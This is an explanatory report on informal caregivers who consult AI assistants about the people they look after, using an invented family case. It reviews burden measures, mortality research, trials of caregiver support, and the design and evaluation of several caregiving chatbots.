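# AI Support for Informal Caregivers and the Interests of the People They Speak For

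## Caregivers, care recipients and the assistants they use

An informal caregiver is a relative or friend who looks after an ill, disabled or old person without pay. The term covers both a daughter who moves back in with her mother and a neighbour who drives someone to dialysis once a week. Informal caregivers provide much of the long-term care in rich countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, reports that across 19 of its members, about 60% of older people with care needs receive only informal care.

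Caregivers have recently begun asking AI assistants for advice. These assistants are conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, or similar products built for caregivers. Spruill (2026), in *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs*, reported for the news site Bridge Michigan that many American caregivers are using them this way. The person being cared for is usually not in the conversation, so the advice affects someone who did not ask for it and cannot correct the caregiver's account. For example, a daughter may ask whether her mother is ready for a care home, and the mother may have to move because of the answer.

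### Who the caregivers are and what they do

The most widely quoted US count of caregivers comes from a survey by AARP, a membership organisation for people over 50, and the National Alliance for Caregiving, a research and advocacy group. AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025) puts the total at 63 million, nearly one adult in four and about 20 million more than in 2015. The respondents were 6,858 caregivers from a nationally representative online panel. The survey included anyone who, in the previous twelve months, had looked after an adult relative or friend, or a child with a complex medical condition or a disability. Of the 63 million, 59 million were caring for an adult.

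That definition is broad, and a narrower one gives a much lower figure. In *Family Caregiving in an Aging America* (Parker, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 US adults, 10% considered themselves a caregiver for a parent aged 65 or over, and 3% for a spouse or partner of that age. Pew's question excludes people caring for friends or younger disabled adults, and probably misses people who provide care but don't call themselves caregivers. AARP's total includes people who helped for a few weeks and then stopped. Only about 37 million of the 59 million were providing care in a given month, according to AHCA/NCAL's *AARP Releases Report on Family Caregivers' Contribution*, a summary by the trade body for American nursing homes and assisted living.

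"Without pay" also needs a qualification. About 11 million of the 59 million receive some money for providing care, typically through public programmes for veterans or people on low incomes, while AARP counts 47.8 million as wholly unpaid. A son who receives a state stipend is a borderline case. The definition excludes paid carers, meaning the staff of agencies and care homes.

Elsewhere the figures are patchier. The OECD finds that 13% of people aged 50 and over in its member countries provide informal care, from 5% in Latvia to more than 20% in Austria and Belgium, and that 61% of informal carers are women. It warns that national surveys define informal care differently. The better global estimates concern dementia. WHO's *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, over 60% of them in low- and middle-income countries, and that their informal carers provide an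 average of five hours of care and supervision a day. Alzheimer's Disease International, a federation of national Alzheimer associations, puts the total at 133 billion hours a year, equivalent to the work of 67 million full-time employees.

American caregivers provide an average of 27 hours of care a week, according to AARP's *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026). This average roughly fits the 37 million people who provide care in a given month, but not all 59 million caregivers, because AARP's annual total of 49.5 billion hours works out to only about 16 hours a week for each of them. Nearly one in four caregivers reports providing 40 hours or more a week, and six in ten also have a job.

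Much of the work caregivers do is ordinary. Among the people in Parker's Pew survey who care for an ageing parent, 52% regularly help with errands, housework or repairs, 42% with managing health care and 39% with managing money. Only 16% regularly help with personal care such as bathing or dressing. AARP's 2025 survey found more hands-on care, with 65% helping in at least one basic activity of daily living (the category that includes bathing and dressing) and over half handling medical or nursing tasks such as injections and wound care. The results probably differ because Pew asked about regular help to a parent and AARP asked about any help to anyone. Few caregivers in AARP's survey have had formal training, with just over 20% instructed in the medical tasks and 11% in the everyday ones. Someone who has to dress a wound and hasn't been shown how has an obvious reason to ask an AI assistant.

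Averages also combine very different caregiving situations. AARP profiles Debbi Harris, a 67-year-old in Minnesota who coordinates round-the-clock care at home for her 32-year-old son, Joshua. He depends on a ventilator and a feeding tube. His father covers the nights, one brother fills in on evening and some overnight shifts, and the other works full-time to help pay the bills. Most research on caregivers and assistants concerns dementia, yet AARP finds that fewer than one in four caregivers of people aged 50 and over look after someone with dementia or another memory problem. Findings from that research may not apply to families like the Harrises.

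### The people in the conversation

The care recipient is the person the caregiver looks after. Some care recipients make all their own decisions and need help only in carrying them out. Others cannot make some or all of their decisions. These groups differ in decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is needed.

A person's capacity to decide depends on the decision and can change over time. A woman with dementia may be able to say which of her children she would like to see on Sunday but unable to understand what selling her house would involve. She may also manage better in the morning than in the evening. A diagnosis of dementia is a reason to check whether she can make a particular decision, but it does not establish that she can't.

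When someone lacks the capacity to make a decision, a surrogate (also called a proxy) makes it for them. Some surrogates are legally appointed, for example under a power of attorney, and others act because they are next of kin. The rules vary from place to place. The caregiver and the surrogate may be different people. For example, a daughter may bathe her mother while a son who lives two hundred miles away has legal authority over their mother's bank account.

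An absent person is anyone whom a conversation with an assistant concerns but who takes no part in it. The care recipient is usually one. Other examples are a brother whose text messages the caregiver quotes, a paid carer she complains about and a doctor whose letter she pastes in.

### Asking an assistant about someone else

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that Americans sent more than 40 million ChatGPT messages a week about healthcare for someone else between 9 and 29 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities* (2026). OpenAI says its method preserves users' privacy, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) notes that the company gave no details of how it identified the messages.

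The figure counts messages, so it doesn't show how many caregivers sent them. One worried daughter may send thirty in a night, and the count presumably also includes messages from a father asking about a toddler's rash. It is still good evidence that people ask about others' health on a very large scale. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) gives a similar-looking figure of more than 40 million, but that is the number of people worldwide who turn to ChatGPT with healthcare questions each day, whether about themselves or someone else.

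Assistants may appeal to caregivers partly because they are available at any hour. A caregiver who is up with a confused parent at five in the morning has few other places to ask. Chengpeng Mou, an OpenAI executive, said that seven in ten health queries from US users arrive outside office hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reveals 600,000 weekly health queries from hospital deserts*. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in American panel, found that health is the main subject of about one conversation in ten over the whole day and about one in eight at five or six in the morning. Neither set of figures separates caregivers from people asking about themselves.

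Most assistants serve one user at a time. One person opens the account, types the question, reads the reply and perhaps rates it, and developers train models partly on judgements of how well a reply served the person who asked. The model bases its answer on the conversation, the developer's instructions and sometimes notes from the same user's earlier chats. This design is sensible for most purposes, because it is simple to build and keeps one customer's conversations away from another's. In caregiving, though, it means the assistant has only the caregiver's description of the care recipient. Suppose a daughter writes that her mother is refusing to eat. The mother may dislike the food, have a sore mouth, or not be hungry at five o'clock. A visiting nurse could ask the mother why she isn't eating, but an assistant can ask only the daughter.

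There are partial exceptions, such as a family described in The Decoder who used a shared ChatGPT project to pool what doctors and nurses had told them about the father's illness. Sharing a project lets more people give their accounts, and they may correct one another, but it does not in itself add the patient's account.

### Three interests

The caregiver has an interest in her own wellbeing, including her sleep, her income and some life outside the house. The care recipient has an interest in safety and good medical care, but also in things that a concern for safety can crowd out, such as moving about freely or having her earlier wishes respected. Families and institutions cannot be relied on to remember these freedoms and wishes. WHO observes that people with dementia frequently lose basic rights and freedoms, and that care homes and hospitals in many countries make extensive use of physical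 restraints and of drugs that serve as restraints, even where regulations protect freedom and choice.

The third interest is privacy, which matters to everyone in the story. The care recipient has a private medical history. The brother wrote his messages to his sister and had no reason to expect a company's computers to process them. The caregiver may be admitting something she has told nobody else.

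The interests of caregivers and care recipients often coincide. A plain explanation of a medication schedule helps both, and advice on bathing someone who is afraid of water can be given without naming anyone. Most people in Parker's survey who regularly help an ageing parent (56%) also say that doing so has been good for the relationship, while 16% say it has been bad for it.

The interests of caregivers, care recipients and other relatives conflict when relief for one person leaves another worse off. A move to a care home may restore a daughter's health but take her mother out of the house where she hoped to die. Paying for a night nurse from the mother's savings may be good for both women but unwelcome to a brother who thinks the money will run out. Privacy is a further difficulty, because an assistant's answer can fit the situation better the more the caregiver reveals, and what she reveals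 is largely about other people. Even one person's interests can conflict. Discretion about a care recipient's home life ordinarily protects her, but it can also shield a relative who is mistreating her.

### An invented case: Ana, Ruth and Luis

Ana, Ruth and Luis are fictional. Ana is 54 and cares at home for her mother, Ruth, who is 82 and has moderate dementia. Ana's brother, Luis, manages Ruth's money.

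Dementia takes a different course in each person, but it generally gets worse. According to WHO, early signs include forgetting recent events, losing track of time and becoming confused even in familiar places. Later, a person may fail to recognise relatives, have trouble eating and drinking, or behave aggressively in ways that distress her and those around her. Someone with moderate dementia, the stage in between, typically needs help every day but can often still say what she wants.

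Ana sends an assistant five messages:

- (a) She writes that she is exhausted and that she shouted at Ruth.
- (b) She asks whether Ruth should move to a care home, which Ruth always said she would refuse.
- (c) She writes that she locks Ruth's bedroom door at night.
- (d) She pastes in Luis's messages and Ruth's medical letter, and asks for a reply to send to Luis.
- (e) She asks for help in persuading the doctor to prescribe a sedative for Ruth, so that she herself can sleep.

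Ana is close to the typical American caregiver. According to AARP, caregivers are 51 years old on average, and three in five are women. Her messages leave out a good deal, as real ones would. They do not establish whether Ruth has the capacity to decide where she lives, or whether either of her children has the legal authority to decide for her. Ana gives no reason for locking the door. Luis is known through what he wrote to his sister, and Ruth through a medical letter and her daughter's account.

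## How caregiver burden is measured and what it does

Ana's message (a), in which she writes that she is exhausted and shouted at Ruth, describes caregiver burden, which is the physical, emotional, social and financial strain of caring. Researchers distinguish objective burden, which an outsider could count (such as hours of care, tasks, lost wages and bills), from subjective burden, which is how heavily those things weigh on the caregiver. The two can differ a good deal. A retired nurse may care for her husband for forty hours a week and feel little strain, while a son who visits his father on Sundays may dread the visit from Thursday onwards.

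How caregivers feel about their finances may matter more than how much money they have. *Financial strain contributes to daily depressive and anxiety symptoms*, a diary study of Hispanic and Latino caregivers of people with dementia, cites earlier research in which caregivers' sense that their income was inadequate predicted depression better than their household income did. But feeling better about objective burden doesn't remove it. An assistant's sympathy might ease Ana's evening, but somebody would still have to get up with Ruth at three in the morning.

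### The Zarit Burden Interview

The most widely used measure of subjective burden is the Zarit Burden Interview, which Zarit and colleagues developed in 1980. It has 22 questions about how often the caregiver feels a particular strain. Each answer is scored from 0 (never) to 4 (nearly always), so the total runs from 0 to 88, and a higher total means more burden. *Caregiver burden and the associated factors in the family caregivers*, a study of relatives of people with schizophrenia, groups the questions into five domains. A longer Persian version, used in *The burden of traumatic brain injury on caregivers*, includes questions about whether the caregiver lacks time for herself because of the patient and whether she feels torn between caring and her other family or work duties.

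Suppose Ana fills in the 22-item version as follows (the answers are invented).

| Domain | Questions | Ana's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with Ruth | 6 | 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 11 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 7 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 16 |
| Social and family life | 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10 |
| Finances | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of control over life | 4 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 7 |
| Total | 22 | | 45 |

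The meaning of Ana's total of 45 depends on which cut-offs are used. The schizophrenia study treats 0 to 21 as little or no burden, 21 to 40 as mild to moderate, 41 to 60 as moderate to severe and 61 to 88 as severe (a score of 21 falls into two bands), so Ana's burden is moderate to severe. *Care burden among Iranian family caregivers of patients with schizophrenia* has a single moderate band from 31 to 60, which makes her burden moderate. *Relation among Caregivers’ Burden, Abuse and Behavioural Disorder in People with Dementia*, which uses a Spanish adaptation, counts any score under 46 as an absence of burden, which would put Ana in the group with none. Because the cut-offs are conventions, a label conveys little without the score.

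Caregivers in *Effectiveness, feasibility, and acceptance of a general practice-based supportive intervention*, a dementia care trial, had a mean score of about 27 when they joined, well below Ana's 45.

The total also doesn't show which problems produced it. A caregiver whose points come from anger and guilt can get the same label as one whose points come from lost evenings, although they need different help. Only one question covers finances, so a caregiver financially ruined by care costs can add at most four points for it. *Assessment of the consequences of caregiving in psychosis* mentions a partial remedy that researchers have proposed in dementia, which is to score 12 of the items as personal strain and 6 separately as role strain. The same study asked caregivers to answer for the previous four weeks, which is not a standard instruction. Without a stated period, it may be hard to tell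 whether a caregiver has had a terrible two weeks or a terrible three years.

For this report, a larger omission is the care recipient. Every answer comes from the caregiver and concerns the caregiver's own feelings. Ana's score of 45 does not show whether Ruth is content or why her door is locked at night.

### How strain builds up

The Zarit score measures a caregiver's strain. The usual explanation for that strain is the stress-process model, which the sociologist Leonard Pearlin and colleagues published in 1990 and which begins with the caregiver's circumstances. *Stressors and common mental disorder in informal carers*, an analysis of an English psychiatric survey, lists socioeconomic status, education, gender and ethnicity among the background factors that influence how caring affects health.

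Primary stressors come next, and they arise directly from the illness and the care. Some are objective, such as Ruth's need for help with washing or her waking at night. Others are subjective, and *Components and Outcomes of Internet-Based Interventions for Caregivers of Older Adults* gives overload and "relational deprivation" as examples. Relational deprivation is the loss of closeness with the person being cared for. Ana may miss being able to ask her mother's advice, even on days when Ruth is no trouble.

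If primary stressors persist, they cause secondary stressors in the rest of the caregiver's life. Role strains are conflicts with relatives, trouble at work, money worries and a shrinking social life. Ana's difficulties with Luis would be role strains. Intrapsychic strains damage how the caregiver sees herself. *Blessings or burdens*, an interview study of Asian families caring for a dying relative, lists four that Pearlin and colleagues described: feeling trapped in the role, losing one's identity in the patient's, feeling incompetent, and seeing no personal growth in the work.

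Together these stressors and strains produce outcomes such as depression, anxiety, poorer physical health and withdrawal from social life. Coping skills and support from other people can reduce the harm along the way, which is one reason two caregivers with the same hours and tasks may fare very differently.

The model is useful mainly because it separates the different points where help could act. A programme that improves Ruth's sleep acts on a primary stressor, an agreement with Luis about money acts on a role strain, and a course in coping acts on Ana's own resources. The model is only a framework, though, and some effects run in both directions. A caregiver who is already depressed may find the same repeated question harder to bear, so that the depression adds to the stressor as well as resulting from it.

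Caring also has rewards, which the model includes as a sense of gain or inner growth. The Pew survey's finding about relationships with ageing parents suggests that these rewards are common. The same person can experience both rewards and strains. *Blessings or burdens* found that relatives' motives for caring for someone at the end of life paralleled their intrapsychic strains. A daughter's sense of duty, for example, can give the work meaning and also make her feel unable to stop. The Zarit interview counts only strains, so a tired caregiver can get the same score whether or not she is glad to be caring.

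### The dispute over mortality

It is fairly well established that caregiving is bad for mood on average. Whether it shortens life is much less clear, and two well-known studies reached opposite results.

*Caregiving as a risk factor for mortality* (Schulz and Beach, 1999) followed 819 people aged 66 to 96 in four US communities, all living with a spouse, for an average of four and a half years, during which 103 of them died. After adjustment for sociodemographic factors and existing disease, people who helped a disabled spouse and felt mental or emotional strain had a 63% higher risk of dying than a comparison group whose spouses were not disabled (relative risk 1.63, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.65). The relative risk was 1.08 (0.61 to 1.90) for those who helped without strain and 1.37 (0.73 to 2.58) for those who had a disabled spouse but did not help. Neither group's risk differed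 reliably from the comparison group's.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The interval for strained caregivers starts at exactly 1.00, the value for no extra risk, and overlaps heavily with the interval for caregivers who felt no strain.

Roth and colleagues reported the opposite in 2013, using REGARDS, a large US cohort set up to study stroke. A later analysis of the cohort, *Reduced Mortality Rates among Caregivers*, matched 3,580 caregivers one to one with non-caregivers on 15 variables covering demographics, health history and health behaviour. The caregivers had more depressive symptoms and perceived more stress, but over seven years they died at a rate 16.5% lower than their matches (hazard ratio 0.835). Roth and Haley (2020), in *Using REGARDS to Study Family Caregiver Well-Being, Health, and Mortality*, suggest that people came to believe caregiving harms physical health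 because earlier studies used convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit). That may be true of much of the older literature, but it doesn't explain Schulz and Beach's result, which also came from a population-based cohort.

Most of the later evidence supports Roth's position, or at least does not support the opposing one. *Age-dependency in mortality of family caregivers* compared 42,256 Finns who received a caregiver's allowance in 2012 with 83,618 controls matched for age, sex and municipality. By 2017, 8.1% of the caregivers and 11.6% of the controls had died, with adjusted hazard ratios of 0.64 for women and 0.73 for men. Cheung, Manvelian and colleagues (2023), in *Being a caregiver does not increase mortality risk at 10-year follow-up*, found no added risk among older Americans, and Elmståhl, Lundholm-Auoja and colleagues (2020), in *Being an older family caregiver does not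 impact healthcare and mortality*, found none in southern Sweden.

Caregivers' lower mortality in the Finnish data probably reflects, at least in part, who becomes a caregiver, so it is not good evidence that caring improves health. The largest difference was in deaths from dementia, where the caregivers' hazard ratio was 0.29. Looking after someone is unlikely to prevent 71% of dementia deaths. A far simpler explanation is that people who are developing dementia rarely take on the care of somebody else. *Mortality, Morbidity and Health-Related Outcomes in Informal Caregivers Compared to Non-Caregivers*, a systematic review, raises the same possibility for the whole literature. Unhealthy people may be less likely to start caring, and unhealthy caregivers may be more likely to drop out of a study.

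Hu (2026), in *Age trajectories of informal caregiving for older people in England*, tested this kind of selection directly by examining whether health in one survey predicted caring in the next. The data covered 12,420 people aged 50 and over, surveyed about every two years, with health scored from 0 to 10. Among married people aged 50, each extra point of health multiplied the odds of caring for a spouse by 0.78, so healthier people were less likely to be caregivers at that age. Each further decade of age multiplied this ratio by 1.13, bringing it to about 1.0 at 70 (0.78 × 1.13²) and about 1.13 at 80, so among older couples the healthier are more likely to be caring. For care of parents, better health went with more caring from age 53. Most deaths also occur in old age, when the Finnish caregivers had their clearest advantage.

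Selection is probably not the whole explanation. *Caregiving reduces mortality risk for most caregivers*, a study based on linked census records, found that caregivers had lower mortality even among people with chronic health problems. The comparison group matters too, because living with a seriously ill spouse may be harmful whether or not one does the caring. A study that compares caregivers with people whose spouses are well will mix up the effects of caring and of the spouse's illness. *Caregiving Behavior Is Associated With Decreased Mortality Risk* tried to separate these effects in 3,376 elderly married Americans by adjusting for how disabled the spouse was, and found that people who gave at least 14 hours of care a week were less likely to die. The raised figure for Schulz and Beach's non-helpers, 1.37, points the same way but is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

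If caregiving changes people's health habits, a study that matches caregivers and non-caregivers on their current habits will miss part of the harm caregiving does. *Association Between Informal Caregiving and Changes in Cardiovascular-related Health Behaviors*, a 15-year Japanese panel study, found that people who provided care for 20 or more hours a week were more likely than non-caregivers to smoke and less likely to exercise or attend health check-ups.

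Strain alone probably can't reconcile the two results, even if strained caregivers die earlier and the rest die later. If a quarter of caregivers are strained and have Schulz and Beach's relative risk of 1.63, the other three-quarters would need a ratio of 0.57 for the ratio among all caregivers to be 0.835 (0.25 × 1.63 + 0.75 × 0.57 = 0.835). Schulz and Beach's estimate for unstrained caregivers was 1.08, and 0.57 is below the lower end of its interval, 0.61. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different controls, but it implies that the REGARDS caregivers were also healthier to begin with in ways that matching missed, that caring has some real benefit, or both.

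Caring probably does not raise mortality on average over five to ten years, though older spouses under strain may be an exception. Ana is 54 and caring for a parent. The evidence would justify an assistant in taking her low mood seriously, but not in warning her that caring was shortening her life.

### What support from people achieves

Trials of caregiver support have mostly tested programmes in which a trained person works with one caregiver over several months. An influential American example is REACH II (Resources for Enhancing Alzheimer's Caregiver Health). *Individualized support for informal caregivers of people with dementia*, a study of its German adaptation, describes the original as nine 90-minute home visits and three 30-minute telephone calls over six months, plus five telephone support groups. The programme includes role-playing, problem-solving, stress management and practice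 in handling difficult behaviour.

The trial, *Enhancing the quality of life of dementia caregivers* (2006), tested the programme in three ethnic or racial groups. According to NIH's *Novel Program Enhances Dementia Caregivers’ Quality of Life* (2006), the programme significantly improved caregivers' quality of life. PsychiatryOnline reported that Hispanic and white caregivers improved most, and that among African Americans the effect was significant for those caring for a spouse but not for those caring for another relative.

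The British START trial had a longer follow-up. Livingston, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical effectiveness of a manual based coping strategy programme*, randomly assigned 260 caregivers of relatives with dementia, 173 to an eight-session coping course and 87 to usual care. Supervised psychology graduates with no clinical training taught the course. The main outcome was the total score on the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 42. Over eight months, the course lowered this score by 1.80 points relative to usual care (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 3.29). The odds of clinical-level depression in the course group were about a quarter of those in the usual-care group.

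Livingston, Manela and colleagues, in *Clinical effectiveness of the START (STrAtegies for RelaTives) psychological intervention*, report an average benefit of 2.00 points (0.63 to 3.38) over six years, with no sign that it faded. Two points out of 42 is not much. The researchers argue that it exceeds the smallest difference patients would notice, but they take that threshold from a study of people with chronic lung disease. The effect on clinical depression is more impressive, with odds one-fifth of those under usual care. Data for the later years are also limited, because scoring stopped when the person with dementia died or moved into a care home. By the last assessment, only 34 caregivers from the course and 13 from usual care were still being scored.

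*Comparative efficacy of interventions for improving quality of life* (Watt, Kadri and colleagues, 2025) is a network meta-analysis of 196 randomised trials with 27,210 caregivers of people with dementia. This method ranks treatments even where no trial compared them directly. Education plus training lowered burden by 6.4 Zarit points more than education alone (95% credible interval 0.9 to 12.2), with an estimated 58% chance that the difference exceeds the smallest important one. A reduction of that size would lower Ana's score from 45 to about 39.

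Some of the other estimates are implausibly large. For cognitive behavioural therapy plus support, the analysis gives a 15.4-point fall in anxiety on a scale whose maximum is 21. START reduced anxiety by about one point on the same scale. Nearly two-thirds of the trials were at high risk of bias from missing data, and a few small trials with extreme results can dominate a comparison in a network like this. The ranking of treatments is therefore less reliable than the general finding that education works better with something added than alone. Other reviews have found effects in the same direction. *Relationship quality perceived by family caregivers of people with dementia* cites a meta-analysis of 280 controlled studies in which programmes with active skills training or several components had the broadest effects, and typical gains were small to moderate.

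The amount of human contact seems to matter. The general-practice trial in which caregivers began with a mean Zarit score of 27 gave each of them five hours of counselling, compared with more than ten and a half in the German version of REACH II. The shorter programme slowed the rise in burden relative to usual care, but by less than the longer one had. Online programmes do worse still. *Online interventions for dementia caregiver burden and self-efficacy* pooled 13 studies and found essentially no effect on burden (standardised mean difference −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.12). Chatbots need their own trials, but that result is a reason not to assume they will help as much as a weekly visitor.

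There is less evidence outside dementia. *Effectiveness of interventions for caregiver burden and quality of life*, a meta-analysis for caregivers of stroke survivors, found sizeable reductions in burden, of 0.71 standard deviations for programmes aimed at the caregiver alone and 0.55 for those that included the survivor. The results varied so much between studies that neither average reliably predicts the effect of any one programme.

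### Whether the care recipient benefits

*The Association Between Caregiver Psychosocial Factors and Depressive Symptoms* pooled 16 studies and found a correlation of 0.32 between caregivers' distress and depressive symptoms in the person with dementia. This leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained, and the correlation may arise because living with a depressed parent is distressing, not because rested, less depressed caregivers give better care. Caregivers' strain may also affect how they rate the other person's quality of life.

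Trials are a better test, and START's result for the care recipients was disappointing. At eight months, the caregivers' quality of life had improved, but that of the people they cared for had not changed reliably (a difference of 0.59 points, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to 1.89). Over six years, people whose relatives took the course lived at home for a median of 42.2 months, against 39.0 under usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio for the rate of moving into a care home was 0.88 (interval 0.58 to 1.35), so the trial is compatible with anything from a large delay to somewhat earlier admission.

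Programmes that work on the care recipient's own problems look more promising. In NIDUS-Family, a British trial with 302 pairs of caregivers and people with dementia, each pair set goals for living well at home, including at least one that directly concerned the person with dementia. Facilitators then supported one group by video or telephone. Yilmaz, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2026), in *A new psychosocial goal-setting and manualised support intervention for independence in dementia*, found that the supported pairs came closer to their goals than the others at both 18 months and two years. Researchers who rated progress separately, without knowing each pair's group, found much the same. The effect on the care recipient's quality of life, as rated by the caregiver, was not significant. Fewer of the supported group had moved into a care home by two years (12.2%, against 15.3% of the others),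 but this difference was not significant either.

Yilmaz and colleagues compare that last result with an earlier meta-analysis of home-support programmes, with 9,053 participants, in which the odds of moving to an institution were about a third lower (odds ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.99). They also note little evidence that programmes aimed mainly at caregivers' stress prevent such moves. This fits the stress-process model. A coping course strengthens the caregiver's resources but leaves the primary stressors largely unchanged, and those stressors may be what ends care at home.

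Sleep is a useful example because Ana's message (e) is about a sedative. *The DREAMS START intervention for sleep in dementia* tested a drug-free programme for people with dementia living at home. Two years after joining, people given the programme still slept better than those given usual treatment, by a margin large enough to matter to them and their families. The programme made no difference to the combined rate of death and care-home admission (hazard ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.50). A programme like this could help Ruth directly, and Ana would presumably sleep better as a result.

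The most favourable evidence comes from low- and middle-income countries. *Effectiveness of Interventions to Support Carers of People With Dementia*, a meta-analysis of trials there, found improvements in both caregivers' burden and care recipients' symptoms, daily functioning, cognition and quality of life. Support may achieve more where families otherwise get very little. But the trials were small, with 1,127 participants across the 17 studies of burden, and small trials tend to overstate effects.

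There is hardly any evidence on whether caregiver support reduces hospital use. *The effect of psychosocial and healthcare interventions on reducing hospitalization*, a 2026 review of reviews, found a single low-quality trial of caregiver support, with 197 participants, which showed no significant effect on emergency visits or admissions. Attrition weakens the evidence elsewhere. Fewer than half of the NIDUS-Family pairs supplied data on the main outcome at two years. The trials also miss caregivers who decline to take part, as 181 of the 472 referred to START did, and these may be the caregivers with the least time.

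The time before someone moves to a care home is an awkward measure of how much the care recipient benefits. Researchers usually count a later move as a success, and it might well be one for Ruth, who always said she would refuse to go. But an earlier move could be better for someone who is lonely or poorly looked after at home, and the admission date alone does not show which is true for a given person.

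## Caregiving chatbots in use and what trials found

Day to day, caregivers mostly use general assistants such as ChatGPT, but researchers have mostly tested chatbots built for caregivers. *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving* (Monin, Angrisani and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of ordinary use. It surveyed 1,300 caregivers between August and October 2025, from a US internet panel that selects its members at random. About 37% had used an assistant for any purpose, and a quarter of those users (121 people, or about 9% of all the caregivers) had used one for caregiving. The share has probably grown since. In November 2026 OpenAI launched free ChatGPT workshops for caregivers in five US cities, together with caregiver and patient groups.

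Of the 121 caregivers, 58% had looked for information and 34% for emotional support. One wrote of ChatGPT, "It gives me support that I'm doing the right thing with my mom." The reassurance may well have been deserved, but ChatGPT based it only on the caregiver's account.

Among people who already used assistants, those who felt unsure how to care for their relative were more likely to use them for caregiving. Stress and lack of time made no measurable difference. Caregivers with weaker internet skills and lower scores on cognitive tests were also more likely to use assistants for this purpose. Monin and colleagues suggest several explanations, for example that a chatbot is easier to use than medical literature or that skilled users distrust its advice, but their data can't distinguish between them. Whichever explanation is right, the people who rely on assistants for caregiving may be less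 able than other users to notice a wrong answer.

### Chatbots built for caregivers

The simplest products deliver text that people wrote in advance. PflegeBot, a German research project, sends caregivers one WhatsApp message a day for 12 weeks, in German or Turkish. If a caregiver types a question, a member of the research team reads it during office hours. CareHeroes, an app that two American memory clinics tried out, has a chatbot that finds the stored question closest to the caregiver's and returns its answer. The answers come from a book by a geriatric psychiatrist. Scripted systems like these can't make up facts, but they offer little help with problems nobody anticipated.

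Other developers use a language model but base its answers on a chosen text. Cheng and Ng (2025), in *The PDC30 Chatbot*, describe a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and takes its advice from a guidebook called *Positive Dementia Caregiving in 30 Days*. It composes a new answer to each question, names the part of the guidebook it used and declines questions unrelated to dementia or caregiving. Cheng and Ng argue that it avoids some of the risks of AI because it only informs and advises, and takes no part in decisions. This argument is not very convincing, since a caregiver who asks how to handle her mother will presumably act on the reply.

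There are many similar projects. ADQueryAid draws on material from the Alzheimer's Association. Twenty caregivers rated it easier to use than an early version of ChatGPT, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*. In Peru, caregivers preferred a generative version of a chatbot called Ana to a scripted one, although they knew it might get things wrong. The University of Alabama's *WEACT* describes a planned app that would teach caregivers a form of psychotherapy. Outside dementia, *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy* is about a chatbot for people caring for chronically ill children.

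A few systems talk to the care recipient instead. CLOVA CareCall telephones people with dementia who live at home. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* (Chan, Ng and Liu, 2026), a review of 40 studies, reports that memory and depression both improved in a study of 80 of them. The study was not randomised, but it did measure outcomes for the people with dementia themselves.

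Caregivers don't always use the conversational features of these products. The review by Chan and colleagues includes a study of NeuViCare, an app for Latino caregivers. About half of the 55 participants registered, and they seldom used the app's interactive AI features. In CareHeroes, by contrast, the chatbot was the most used feature.

### How one chatbot asks before it advises

A Taiwanese system shows what a careful design looks like in practice. Lim, Tang and Chang (2026), in *Assessment-Before-Intervention*, built a chatbot on the messaging app LINE for people caring for a relative with dementia. They start from the observation that a caregiver's first message rarely contains enough to justify advice. Their material is the Chinese handbook of iSupport, the WHO's self-help programme for dementia caregivers, which they divided into 23 passages. A language model, normally Anthropic's Claude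 Haiku, handles each message in up to four steps:

1. It identifies the behaviour that troubles the caregiver, anything she has mentioned about triggers, timing and frequency, and how she seems to feel.
2. It applies five safety principles. Behaviour in dementia expresses an unmet need and is not deliberate. A sudden change calls for a check on physical causes such as infection, pain or medication. The surroundings should change before anyone expects the person to. Coercion, such as forced bathing, makes agitation worse. And if the caregiver believes that her relative is acting out of spite, the reply must deal with that belief before it offers practical tips.
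3. If no principle requires an immediate response and the model knows at least one detail of the context, it gives advice.
4. Otherwise it asks a question aimed at the missing detail. After three rounds of questions it advises anyway and admits what it still doesn't know.

The software first looks for about 100 keywords to find the right passage. If none appears, it compares the meaning of the message with that of each passage and takes up to two close matches. The second search matters because caregivers don't use the same terms as handbooks. Someone whose father "gets up walking at night" may never write "nocturnal wandering". The software also requires every reply to acknowledge the caregiver's feelings in some way.

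In one test, a reviewer playing a caregiver asked about a grandfather who slept during the day and not at night. The chatbot asked whether this was new and what he did when he was awake. The reviewer said he tidied the wardrobe at midnight. The chatbot then asked how long this had been going on and when he slept during the day. The reviewer replied that he usually fell asleep after dinner, took his sleeping pill and woke at two or three in the morning. The chatbot suggested more activity during the day, a later bedtime, restricting his access to the drawers, and asking a doctor about the timing of the pill.

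Ana's message (e), about a sedative for Ruth, concerns a similar problem. A few questions like these might show that Ruth's evening routine needs changing more than her prescriptions do. But the chatbot questions only the caregiver. Its first principle is that behaviour is communication, yet nobody asks the grandfather what he wants from the wardrobe, and one suggestion is to keep him out of it.

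Four reviewers (two nurses, a dementia educator and a nursing student) each tried 13 scenarios and rated the replies about 4.8 out of 5 on average. This average is not very informative because the reviewers came from the lead researcher's professional network. The student also gave lower scores than the other three. The student's averages ranged from 4.15 to 4.46, while the others' ranged from 4.85 to 5.00.

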